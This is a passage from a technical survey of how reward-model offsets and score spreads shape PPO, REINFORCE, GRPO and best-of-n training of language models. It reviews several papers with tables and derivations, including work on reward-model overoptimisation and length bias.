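The gain is large for summaries and small or absent for the other tasks. With 500 test prompts, the 51.8% for safety is well within chance. PairRM, another reward model, ranked the contrastive version higher 76 to 77% of the time on all three tasks, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the judge. When GPT-4 and human annotators compared answers to requests for help, the contrastive version's wins exceeded its losses by 2.9 percentage points with one baseline response and 18.5 with five. This fits the idea that a more precise baseline removes more of the offset, although that comparison used only 100 prompts.

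Shen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the improvement, including that the method penalises rewards the model is unsure about. But the method subtracts the same number from the reward of every response to a prompt, so by the argument above it cannot change which policy is best. Any benefit from the subtraction itself must come from less noisy or more stable training. They also rescaled the rewards, multiplying the contrastive reward by the ratio of the average original reward to the average contrastive reward. This affects the size of the updates and the strength of the reward relative to the KL penalty, so some of the improvement may come from the rescaling.

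Rewards rose most on prompts where the initial policy had scored poorly. Shen and colleagues describe these as the harder prompts, but some may simply have had low offsets.

*Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) builds the correction into the reward model. It adds a small output layer that learns to predict, from the prompt alone, the average score of the responses to that prompt. PPO then uses the score minus this prediction. The method needs no extra responses and also works for new prompts.

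The table gives results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, using either an ordinary reward model or a corrected one. The models were evaluated on four tests of knowledge and reasoning and on MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations out of 10.

| Test | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 43.82 | 43.84 |
| DROP | 29.53 | 31.61 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 31.65 | 30.99 |
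| TruthfulQA | 36.57 | 38.50 |
| MT-Bench | 3.09 | 2.98 |

The correction helped on two tests, made little difference on one and slightly hurt results on the other two. A version that also corrected for response length scored much better on MT-Bench, at 3.67, but that gain can't be attributed to the offset correction alone.

The extra layer also changes the reward model, because training now pulls each score towards the prediction for its prompt. On the chat part of a reward-model benchmark, accuracy at picking the better response fell from 89.7% to 74.0%. Subtracting an offset leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged, so it could not have caused this drop. The PPO results therefore reflect both the removal of offsets and a different ranking.

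Wang, Shi and colleagues found that reward models can learn to favour a format, such as a technical article, even when the prompt asks for something else. When a prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, the ordinary reward model gave a technical article −3.01 and an actual advertisement −3.15, while the corrected model ranked the advertisement first. Unlike an offset, a format preference changes the ranking within a prompt, so this part of the problem they want to solve would also harm best-of-n and GRPO.

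### PPO and REINFORCE with the same reward model

*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares PPO with REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient step without PPO's clipping, using the same reward model for both. For REINFORCE, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues drew four responses to each prompt and subtracted from each reward the average of the other three, which cancels any offset shared by all four. The result is 4/3 of the reward's difference from the average of all four, so apart from this constant factor, the advantages are those of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

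Both runs started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Language models graded the results on three benchmarks.

| Policy | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, PPO gained 2.9 points and REINFORCE gained 29.3. A best-of-n test would have given this reward model a single result, so it could not have predicted both gains. REINFORCE also reached higher reward-model scores, so PPO did worse at least partly because it raised the training reward less. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because it can be biased and unstable, whereas the average reward of the other responses to a prompt is an unbiased estimate of that prompt's expected reward.

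That explanation is plausible, but other differences between the runs could also explain the result. REINFORCE used four times as many responses as PPO in each training step. The PPO value function started as a copy of the reward model and had only 30 steps of pretraining, which may have left it with the errors at early tokens that *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* describes. The runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and number of steps. PPO's settings were tuned more extensively because it was more sensitive to them, so a lack of tuning does not explain why it came second.

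## How reward spread decides which prompts training attends to

A value function that exactly predicts each prompt's average reward removes the offsets from PPO's advantages but leaves the spreads unchanged. Suppose two responses to prompt A have rewards of 6 and 4, and two responses to prompt B have −4.9 and −5.1, so the spreads are 1 and 0.1. With predictions of 5 and −5, PPO's advantages are ±1 for A and ±0.1 for B, which gives A ten times the weight of B. Whitening keeps this ratio because it divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. GRPO divides by each prompt's own spread, so its advantages are ±1 for both prompts.

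Weighting A ten times as heavily as B is right if A's answers really differ ten times as much in quality, because improving A then raises the average true reward more. But annotators may have found A's answers easier to compare, in which case PPO gives B too little weight because of an arbitrary difference in reward scale. GRPO's equal weights prevent this, but they also ignore any real difference in spread.

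Best-of-n has no such trade-off because it chooses a response for each prompt separately. Here it returns the responses that scored 6 and −4.9. In training, the two prompts share one set of parameters and a limited number of steps, so an error in the reward scale for one prompt can affect what the policy learns about the other.

### Spread and the KL penalty

Multiplying one prompt's rewards by a positive number $a$ changes that prompt's part of the objective to

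$$a\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = a\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{a}\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

The bracket contains the original objective with a KL coefficient of $\beta/a$. If the policy could take any form, each prompt would have its own optimum, and the factor outside the bracket would not change it. Multiplying a prompt's rewards by $a$ would then change the optimum exactly as dividing its KL coefficient by $a$ would.

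Suppose the reference policy gives the two responses to each prompt equal probability, and the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is 0.5. Under the optimal policy, the log-odds of the better response equal the reward gap divided by $\beta$, which is 4 for A and 0.4 for B. That policy therefore gives the better response 98% of the time on A but only 60% of the time on B, and longer training would not change these limits. Without the penalty, both would approach 100%, with B taking longer.

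In a real network, the factor outside the bracket also matters. When a parameter change improves A's answers and harms B's, the objective gives a shift towards A's better answer ten times the weight of an equal shift towards B's.

GRPO standardises the rewards within each prompt and uses the same KL coefficient for every prompt, so it treats A and B identically. The reward spread also shrinks as the policy comes to favour one response, so dividing by it makes the reward term stronger relative to the KL penalty as training goes on.

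### Why low variance slows training

Razin and colleagues prove that a small spread can make training very slow, whatever the reward model's accuracy. They analyse exact, very small gradient steps on the KL-penalised objective. Let $\bar v$ be the reward variance (the square of the spread) for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward on a prompt by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

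$$\bar v^{-1/3}$$

The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's scores. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. For a simplified policy in which every response has its own parameter, the minimum time for a prompt grows faster as its spread shrinks, in proportion to one over the spread.

The gradient of the average reward shrinks with the reward variance, which explains why training starts slowly. A small gradient could still grow quickly, so the proof also shows that the higher derivatives shrink, which keeps the gradient's growth slow.

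A second theorem, for the simplified policy, compares two extreme reward models. The first ranks all responses perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores. The second gives one good response a score of 1 and all others scores near zero, in almost entirely the wrong order. Training with the first can take arbitrarily long, while training with the second takes time at most inversely proportional to the starting policy's probability of producing the good response. In best-of-n, though, no reward model can beat the perfect ranking. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so Razin and colleagues don't conclude that accuracy is harmful.

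These proofs assume that training follows the gradient of the objective. They don't cover GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which rescales that gradient separately for each prompt.

### A perfectly accurate reward model that taught slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on 8,284 UltraFeedback prompts. They used ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, in place of the true reward. They trained with RLOO, the form of REINFORCE tested in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. RLOO cancels offsets but does not divide by the spread.

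Five of the reward models were trained on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs generated by the policy. Razin and colleagues made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts. This shrank the gaps between scores on those prompts but preserved every ranking within a prompt. They then rescaled each reward model's scores to an overall standard deviation of 1 across 5,000 responses.

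| Reward model | Average variance within prompts | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, shrunken gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
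| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The reward model with the perfect ranking raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. It would have picked the same responses as ArmoRM on every prompt in best-of-n, but half of the prompts contributed almost nothing to training in RLOO.

Early in training, using one of the less accurate reward models even raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM directly. Accuracy mattered more later, because with the less accurate models the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. Policies trained with accurate models also generally reached a given true reward with less KL divergence.

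After one epoch, which covered about half the prompts, Razin and colleagues correlated properties of the six reward models with the gains in reward. Variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the gain in true reward. Accuracy on the policy's responses had correlations of −0.76 and −0.28, respectively. The average of variance and accuracy correlated most strongly with the gain in true reward, at 0.94.

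The negative figures for accuracy come largely from the model with shrunken gaps. Among the other five, accuracy on the policy's own responses and variance give the same order, so this experiment can't show which of the two made them more effective for training. The correlation with true reward was also weaker, between 0.26 and 0.41, in three repeats with a one-billion-parameter policy.

Rescaling each model by its overall standard deviation also affects the comparison. Since the total variance is 1, ArmoRM's within-prompt variance of 0.256 means that about 74% of its variation lies between prompts. Rescaling therefore leaves a reward model that has large offsets between prompts with smaller gaps within them. In a further run with the smaller policy, Razin and colleagues instead divided by the average spread within prompts, which gave all the models the same average within-prompt variance.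 The original variances still correlated at 0.94 with the gain in training reward, but at only 0.28 with the gain in true reward.

### Different policies and the GRPO runs

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. Suppose a reward model gives one response a high score and all others the same low score. The rewards vary widely if the policy often produces that response, but hardly at all if it almost never does. Razin and colleagues use this construction to prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy.

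They then trained several policies with RLOO using four public reward models. For each of the three policies with about one billion parameters, a different reward model gave the largest gain in true reward, although the lead was tiny for one of them. For all three policies with about three billion parameters, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the largest gain. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the highest variance, always gave the largest gain in its own score, but it was the least accurate on the policies' responses and never gave the largest gain in true reward.

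Razin and colleagues repeated the runs for the smaller policies with GRPO. If GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakened the effect of variance, the correlation between variance and the gain in training reward should be lower in these runs. The table gives the correlations for the four reward models, calculated from the published results.

| Policy | Training reward, RLOO | Training reward, GRPO | True reward, RLOO | True reward, GRPO |
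|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.56 | −0.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.14 | −0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.23 | −0.09 |

The division barely changed the correlation with training reward. But four reward models per policy is a very small sample, and some of the differences in true reward are within the variation between runs, so the last two columns mainly show that variance predicted quality poorly here.

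A likely reason for the correlation under GRPO is the unit of measurement. After rescaling, a reward model with more of its variance within prompts has more room for its score to rise when the policy switches to better responses. Larger updates can't explain the correlation, because the runs drew two responses to each prompt, and in groups of two GRPO's advantages have the same size whatever the gap between the two rewards.

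The GRPO runs also left out the reward model with the perfect ranking and shrunken gaps, which would have been the most direct test. Standardisation cancels the factor of 0.001, so GRPO should compute the same advantages as with ArmoRM (apart from the effect of any small constant added to the denominator), and the failure seen with this reward model in RLOO should disappear. But its small gaps were exact scaled-down copies of ArmoRM's. In an ordinary reward model, small gaps may be mostly error, and then enlarging them is less clearly helpful.

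### The case for dividing by the standard deviation

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division gives each prompt a suitable step size. They study right-or-wrong rewards, whose variance is $p(1-p)$ when the policy answers correctly with probability $p$. The curvature of a prompt's objective measures how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move, and high curvature calls for small steps. For a simplified policy, they prove that the curvature is at most a constant times the variance. Prompts with low variance therefore have low curvature, and training can take larger steps on them.

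GRPO divides each prompt's gradient by the standard deviation of its rewards. A prompt that the policy gets right half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its gradient is multiplied by 2. At a success rate of 99%, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the multiplier is about 10. The step size is therefore about five times larger at 99% than at 50%, while the upper bound on curvature is about 25 times smaller.

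From this, Ge and colleagues derive a better convergence guarantee for GRPO than for the same method without the division, as long as the average standard deviation stays below 0.4. A single prompt's standard deviation is below 0.4 when its success rate is below 20% or above 80%. The proof assumes exact gradients and a single correct answer to each question. It also assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect the others, which was roughly true at the start of their training runs but not at the end.

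The experiments testing this prediction used eight responses per prompt on mathematics problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, all methods performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, dividing by each prompt's standard deviation was about 3 percentage points ahead of no division on easy problems and 7 points ahead on hard ones, but the lead then narrowed. With a seven-billion-parameter policy, division also helped in a single run on harder problems, but it made no clear difference when the policy could already solve most of the training set.

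This is reasonable evidence for dividing by the standard deviation when a program checks the answers. The standard deviation then depends only on the success rate, so no prompt's rewards have an arbitrary scale. With a learned reward model, the standard deviation also reflects how readily annotators agreed and how much error the scores contain, and neither of these measures how large a training step is safe for that prompt.

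### The case that the division magnifies noise

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models each reward as a true value plus an error. If the true values have variance $v$ and the errors have variance $\tau^2$, the rewards have a variance of about $v + \tau^2$. GRPO scales this variance to 1 for every prompt, including prompts where nearly all of it comes from error.

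Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 on three prompts whose true spreads are 1, 0.1 and 0.

| True spread | Share of variance that is real | Average squared advantage, no division | Average squared advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0 | 0% | 0.01 | 1 |

When GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, the share of total squared advantage that comes from real differences between responses falls from 97% to 50%. The rest comes from reward errors. These errors do little harm in best-of-n, because choosing the wrong response from several nearly equal ones barely lowers quality, but in GRPO they change parameters that other prompts also depend on.

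Li and colleagues tested this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 10,000 prompts from real chats and a Bradley-Terry reward model. Removing the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, from 48.7% to 52.6%. The win rate on creative-writing prompts from Arena Hard rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the error ranges overlap slightly. In two other comparisons, which also rewarded the policy for varied responses, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5.3 and 3.5 points, while the Arena Hard win rate rose by 6.6 points in one and fell by 0.9 in the other. Removing the division made little difference on mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards.

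These results support the noise argument for learned reward models, but they don't isolate noise as the cause. Removing the division also restores any real differences in importance between prompts and changes the strength of the rewards relative to the KL penalty. Adding known amounts of error to a reliable reward model would be a more direct test.

As Li and colleagues summarise it, the objection behind Dr. GRPO is that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. This objection applies even when rewards aren't noisy. Ge and colleagues regard the same fivefold difference in weight as a suitable adjustment of the step size. If the aim is to raise the average success rate, the extra weight is a bias, though it may still speed up training.

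*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a study of language-model agents, supports part of the noise argument. Wang and colleagues sorted training prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured the gradients for each group. Gradients from the rewards grew with the variance, while gradients from the KL term and the entropy term, which encourages varied output, stayed about the same. The KL and entropy terms therefore had more influence on the update for prompts with little variance. Wang and colleagues argue that these terms push the policy towards generic reasoning that barely depends on the prompt.

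Training on different quarters of the prompts gave similar results. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the policy solved 21.1% of puzzles when trained only on the quarter with the highest reward variance and 11.0% when trained only on the quarter with the lowest. Wang and colleagues therefore propose keeping, at each step, just enough of the highest-variance prompts to account for a chosen share of the total variance, such as 90%. Across four tasks, this filter raised GRPO's average success rate from 67.5% to 71.2%.

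The filter's success suggests that low-variance prompts can do more harm than good, but not that GRPO's division is the cause, since PPO benefited even more. Without the filter, Dr. GRPO, which omits that division, averaged 55.8%, well below GRPO. The whole difference came from FrozenLake, a navigation game in which Dr. GRPO succeeded 23.2% of the time and GRPO 70.9%. Moves in FrozenLake sometimes slip at random, so luck affects the rewards, and by the noise argument Dr. GRPO should have done better there.

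The dispute remains open. The division seems helpful or harmless when rewards are exact, and the best evidence against it comes from a learned reward model. But FrozenLake doesn't fit a simple rule that noisy rewards make the division harmful.

### What the variants bring back

Changing GRPO's normalisation also changes which differences between prompts affect training. The table shows the results of four versions of the normalisation for prompt A, with rewards of 6 and 4, and prompt B, with rewards of −4.9 and −5.1.

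| Method | Subtracts | Divides by | Advantage of A's better response | Advantage of B's better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | prompt mean | prompt standard deviation | +1 | +1 |
| Dr. GRPO | prompt mean | nothing | +1 | +0.1 |
| GRPO with batch-wide division | prompt mean | batch standard deviation | +1.41 | +0.14 |
| REINFORCE++, basic form | batch mean | batch standard deviation | +1.19 | −0.97 |

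Dr. GRPO still cancels offsets, but it again gives A ten times the weight of B. Reward gaps therefore have to be comparable across prompts, as they do in PPO with a perfect value function. A developer who switches from GRPO to Dr. GRPO to reduce noise also takes on this requirement.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps the ten-to-one ratio. It removes only the reward model's overall scale, which makes it easier to reuse settings such as the KL coefficient with another reward model. But the size of a prompt's advantages then depends on the rest of the batch. Adding a third prompt with a spread of 10 would shrink the advantage of A's better response from 1.41 to 0.17.

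REINFORCE++, which Jian Hu introduced in 2025, uses batch-wide normalisation without a value function. Its basic form subtracts the batch mean, so it depends on offsets as well as spreads, and B's better response gets a negative advantage. PPO with whitening starts with the same problem, but its value function can later correct it. Another form of REINFORCE++ first subtracts each prompt's mean, which gives the batch-wide division in the table.

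In Ge and colleagues' experiments with the smaller policy, dividing by the reward spread within each prompt, as GRPO does, worked better than dividing by the spread across the whole batch. Answers were scored only as right or wrong, so the comparison doesn't show how either method would perform with a learned reward model whose scale is inconsistent across prompts.

Prompt selection can make training depend on reward spread again, even when GRPO still divides by each prompt's standard deviation. *RAGEN-2* filters prompts by comparing their reward variances. With a learned reward model, this filter could discard a useful prompt merely because the model scores its responses on a smaller scale.

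Ge and colleagues propose IS-GRPO, which samples prompts in proportion to the standard deviation of their rewards and then applies GRPO's standardised update. It would sample prompt A ten times as often as prompt B and take equally large steps on both. Averaged over many draws, the updates point in the same direction as the gradient of the ordinary average reward, so A again gets ten times as much weight as B.

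### When a difference between prompts matters

Standardising rewards within a group can also hide a difference that a developer wants to control. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention, which should not affect the answer. GRPO standardises each prompt's rewards separately, so its update does not reflect any difference between the two prompts' average rewards.

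Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on conversations that made no reference to people, then trained it with GRPO and a Bradley-Terry reward model. Its responses became more helpful, but the differences between demographic groups grew. Of the five training methods in the study, ordinary GRPO produced the largest gap between groups on a yes-or-no decision test, and language-model judges rated its open-ended answers the least consistent between groups.

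The bias comes from the reward model, not from GRPO's standardisation. The reward model preferred somewhat different responses depending on the group the prompt mentioned, and GRPO taught the policy to follow those preferences. Best-of-n with the same reward model would follow them too. PPO wouldn't automatically remove the difference either, because with a good value function it also subtracts each prompt's average reward.

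Bradley-Terry training does not determine each prompt's reward offset, so comparing the two prompts' raw averages is unreliable. Demir and colleagues therefore swap the demographic words in one prompt's responses and score the edited responses under the other prompt, alongside that prompt's own responses, so that any offset affects both sets equally. Their method adds a correction to GRPO's standardised rewards to push the two averages together.

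The corrected policy reached a similar reward on prompts that mentioned no demographic group. Its open-ended answers received the highest marks for consistency, but it did not regain the consistency of the starting model. All four alternatives to ordinary GRPO in the study slowed the growth of bias, but none stopped it.

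## When a best-of-n result should predict a training result

Best-of-n and GRPO both ignore prompt offsets, but their results can still differ. Whether a best-of-n result predicts a GRPO result depends on how each method uses the rest of the reward information.

### A case in which the prediction works

The following derivation doesn't come from a published paper. It gives the argument its best chance by assuming that, for each prompt, the scores and true rewards of the policy's responses follow a joint normal distribution. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between them, $s$ the standard deviation of the true rewards, $t$ the reward spread and $m$ the mean score. If the policy's average true reward is $\mu$, a response that scores $r$ has an expected true reward of

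$$\mu + \rho s\,\frac{r - m}{t}$$

Best-of-n picks the response with the largest standardised score, $(r-m)/t$. The average of this largest score is $e_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws, which is about 1.03 for $n = 4$, 1.77 for $n = 16$ and 2.34 for $n = 64$. The average gain in true reward is therefore $\rho s\, e_n$.

For training, suppose that the policy can adjust the probability of each response separately and takes a natural-gradient step, an idealised update that measures distance by the change in the policy's outputs instead of the change in its parameters. A step of size $\eta$ multiplies each response's probability by $\exp(\eta A)$, where $A$ is its advantage, and rescales the results to sum to 1. For small $\eta$, the average true reward rises by $\eta$ times the covariance between the advantages and the true rewards. (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy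 Gradient Estimation* (2026) also writes the policy gradient for a single prompt as a covariance, which adding a constant to the rewards leaves unchanged.)

GRPO's advantage is the standardised score when the group is large, and PPO's advantage is $r - m$ when the value function is perfect.

| Method | Gain in true reward on one prompt |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | $\rho s\, e_n$ |
| GRPO | $\eta\,\rho s$ |
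| PPO | $\eta\,\rho s\, t$ |

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gives a similar formula for training a policy to imitate its own successful attempts when the measure of success is imperfect. The gain equals what the true measure would give, multiplied by the correlation between the two measures and by the ratio of their relative spreads. Like PPO's formula, this one depends on spread.

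The expected result over many prompts is the average of these gains. For best-of-n and GRPO, that is a constant times the average of $\rho s$. The constant is the same for every reward model, so the two methods must rank any set of reward models in the same order. PPO weights each prompt by its reward spread, so it can rank them differently.

Suppose two reward models, P and Q, score responses to a request for a poem and a request for a recipe. The true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 on both prompts. Both models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 on the poem and 2 on the recipe.

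| | Reward model P | Reward model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on the poem | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Correlation on the recipe | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Average gain, best-of-16 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Average gain, GRPO | 0.40$\eta$ | 0.35$\eta$ |
| Average gain, PPO | 0.26$\eta$ | 0.43$\eta$ |

Best-of-16 and GRPO do better with P, and PPO does better with Q. P is most accurate on the poem, but its scores there have a small spread, so PPO learns little from them. Multiplying all of either model's scores by the same factor wouldn't help, because the spread on the recipe would still be ten times the spread on the poem. If the spread were the same on both prompts, PPO would do better with P too.

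Under these assumptions, the argument's conclusion is correct because the scores are normal, even though its premise that GRPO needs only their order is false. The only increasing functions that turn one normal distribution into another are straight lines, so the order of the scores determines the gaps between them up to a shift and a rescaling, and GRPO cancels both.

### How far each method moves the policy

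The GRPO formula describes a step of size $\eta$, and a training run takes many. To compare a finished policy with a best-of-n result, it helps to know how far each has moved from the starting policy. Researchers usually measure this with the KL divergence, in nats, the unit that results from natural logarithms. For best-of-n the standard figure is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 0.6 nats at $n = 4$, 1.8 at $n = 16$ and 3.2 at $n = 64$.

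Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. For example, if the policy has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most make it always give the better one, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ becomes. The bound is nearly exact when every response is very unlikely, as with long answers and a modest $n$.

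In the normal model, the GRPO formula holds for steps of any size, and the divergence on each prompt is $\eta^2/2$. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats. At the same divergence, GRPO has $\eta = 1.92$ and gains $1.92\rho s$, compared with $1.77\rho s$ for best-of-16. Both methods also move the policy about equally far on every prompt, whereas PPO's divergence on a prompt is $\eta^2 t^2/2$, which is 100 times as large for the recipe as for the poem. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites proofs that best-of-n is asymptotically equivalent to KL-constrained reinforcement learning. These proofs support comparing the methods on a single prompt, but they don't show how training divides its divergence between prompts.

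The classic comparison of best-of-n with actual training is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a reward model with six billion parameters stand in for human judges and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then used the smaller models for best-of-n and for PPO without a KL penalty. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in true reward:

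$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants with different values for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the KL coefficient. Both curves rise and then fall as the policy begins to exploit errors in the reward model. The best-of-n curve was fitted to data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and correctly predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats.

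PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to start damaging it. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases divergence without improving quality. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods. When they plotted true reward against the reward model's score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO peaked at a higher true reward.

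Under both methods, larger reward models lost less to exploitation, so a best-of-n test would have broadly predicted which reward models worked better with PPO. But this was an easy test, because the reward models came from one family and differed mainly in size and amount of training data, and a model that is better in every respect should perform better under any method. The experiments also predate GRPO.

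A later result covers the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the choice of a response as picking from independent normal draws with the help of $M$ comparisons. They prove that with a divergence of $K$, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Beyond a certain point, moving the policy further doesn't help without more comparisons. They tested how the highest achievable true reward depends on the number of comparisons, $M$, using up to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They measured this maximum for both best-of-n and the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective. For a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99% of the variation in both cases.

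This is good evidence that best-of-n and the ideal solution respond similarly to better reward models. It is weaker evidence about training, because both methods chose from the same 8,192 responses that the starting policy generated for each prompt. Aouad and colleagues leave policy training for future work.

### Scores that are not normal

Without normality, best-of-n and GRPO depend on different properties of the scores. GRPO's gain for a small step is still $\eta\rho s$, because that formula needs only the ordinary correlation. Best-of-n depends on each score's percentile $u$, and gives a response at that percentile a weight of $n u^{n-1}$. When a reward model ranked eight responses perfectly but gave the best one 20 instead of 8, its correlation with the true rewards was 0.82. By the formula, GRPO's first step gains 18% less than it would with the correct scores, while best-of-n's result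 does not change.

Rare, extreme errors are a more serious departure from normality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compare reward models with light-tailed errors, such as normally distributed ones, to reward models with heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are much more likely than under a normal distribution. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy but are no better than it. Kwa and colleagues prove that light and heavy tails differ in a similar way for a policy that keeps only responses above a high score, which resembles best-of-n with a large $n$.

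Heavy tails would therefore eventually harm all three methods, but at different rates. In best-of-n, a winning score of 1,000 has the same effect as any other winning score. GRPO's advantages can't exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$ in a group of $G$, while PPO's grow with the score unless the implementation limits rewards.

The problem may be uncommon in practice. Kwa and colleagues found that one public reward model's scores for 16,000 sampled texts were approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so unlikely that producing it 1% of the time would require over 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would barely raise the average score. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't guarantee them, and light-tailed errors can still depend on the true reward. Gao and colleagues note that if the errors were normal and independent of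 the true reward, the true reward would never fall as the score rose, but it did fall in their experiments.

### Prompts that share parameters

The derivation also assumes that the policy can change its answers to one prompt without affecting its answers to any other. In a real network, an update on the poem prompt also changes the answers to the recipe prompt, so the training result depends partly on whether the reward model makes the same mistake on both.

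Suppose that the quality and length of responses vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. One reward model's score is quality plus random noise that differs for every response and also has a standard deviation of 1. The other model's score is quality plus length, although length has no value. Both scores have a correlation of 0.71 with quality, and best-of-16 raises quality by an average of 1.25 with either model.

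Now suppose the policy can learn only general habits, such as writing better or writing longer. With the noisy reward model, the noise averages out over many prompts because no habit produces it, so the policy learns only to write better. With the length-biased model, the policy also learns to write longer, and just as quickly. Both policies gain the same amount of quality per step, but the length bias doubles the KL divergence. At equal divergence, the noisy model gives a 41% larger gain in quality, and its advantage grows if long answers eventually annoy users. A best-of-n test can't detect this difference, which affects both GRPO and PPO.

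There is some evidence that prompts interact in training. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy on one category of prompts tended to track its best-of-n results in that category, but not its PPO results. They suggest that different types of prompt may influence each other during PPO.

### Good responses that start out rare

Unlike a natural-gradient step, an ordinary gradient step favours responses that are already common. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can slow training on the true reward when there is one excellent response, one mediocre response and many bad ones. If the excellent response is rare enough, the policy first learns to give the mediocre one almost every time, which makes the excellent one even rarer. The policy can then take arbitrarily long to move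 away from the mediocre response. Training with a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response the lowest score avoids this delay.

The same error would also greatly reduce the true reward from best-of-n. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, and starting probabilities of 1%, 20% and 79%. With the correct scores, best-of-16 achieves an average true reward of 0.79. If the 0.8 response is scored −1 instead, and ties are broken at random, the average falls to −0.39.

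Shang and colleagues found a related effect with GRPO. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on prompts with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. Best-of-n would return a fully correct response equally often with either reward, because such a response gets the top score from both. But when one constraint was much easier than the other, GRPO with partial credit could produce a policy that met only the easy one, while GRPO with the all-or-nothing reward produced a policy that met both. In some other runs, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

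### Bad responses that best-of-n rarely sees

Best-of-n draws only from the starting policy. A best-of-16 test on 500 prompts uses 8,000 responses, so a flaw that affects one response in 10,000 has about a 45% chance of never appearing. The *DeepSeekMath* run drew more than nine million responses, so about 900 would have such a flaw even if training didn't make it more common. If the reward model scores flawed responses highly, training makes the flaw more common in later groups.

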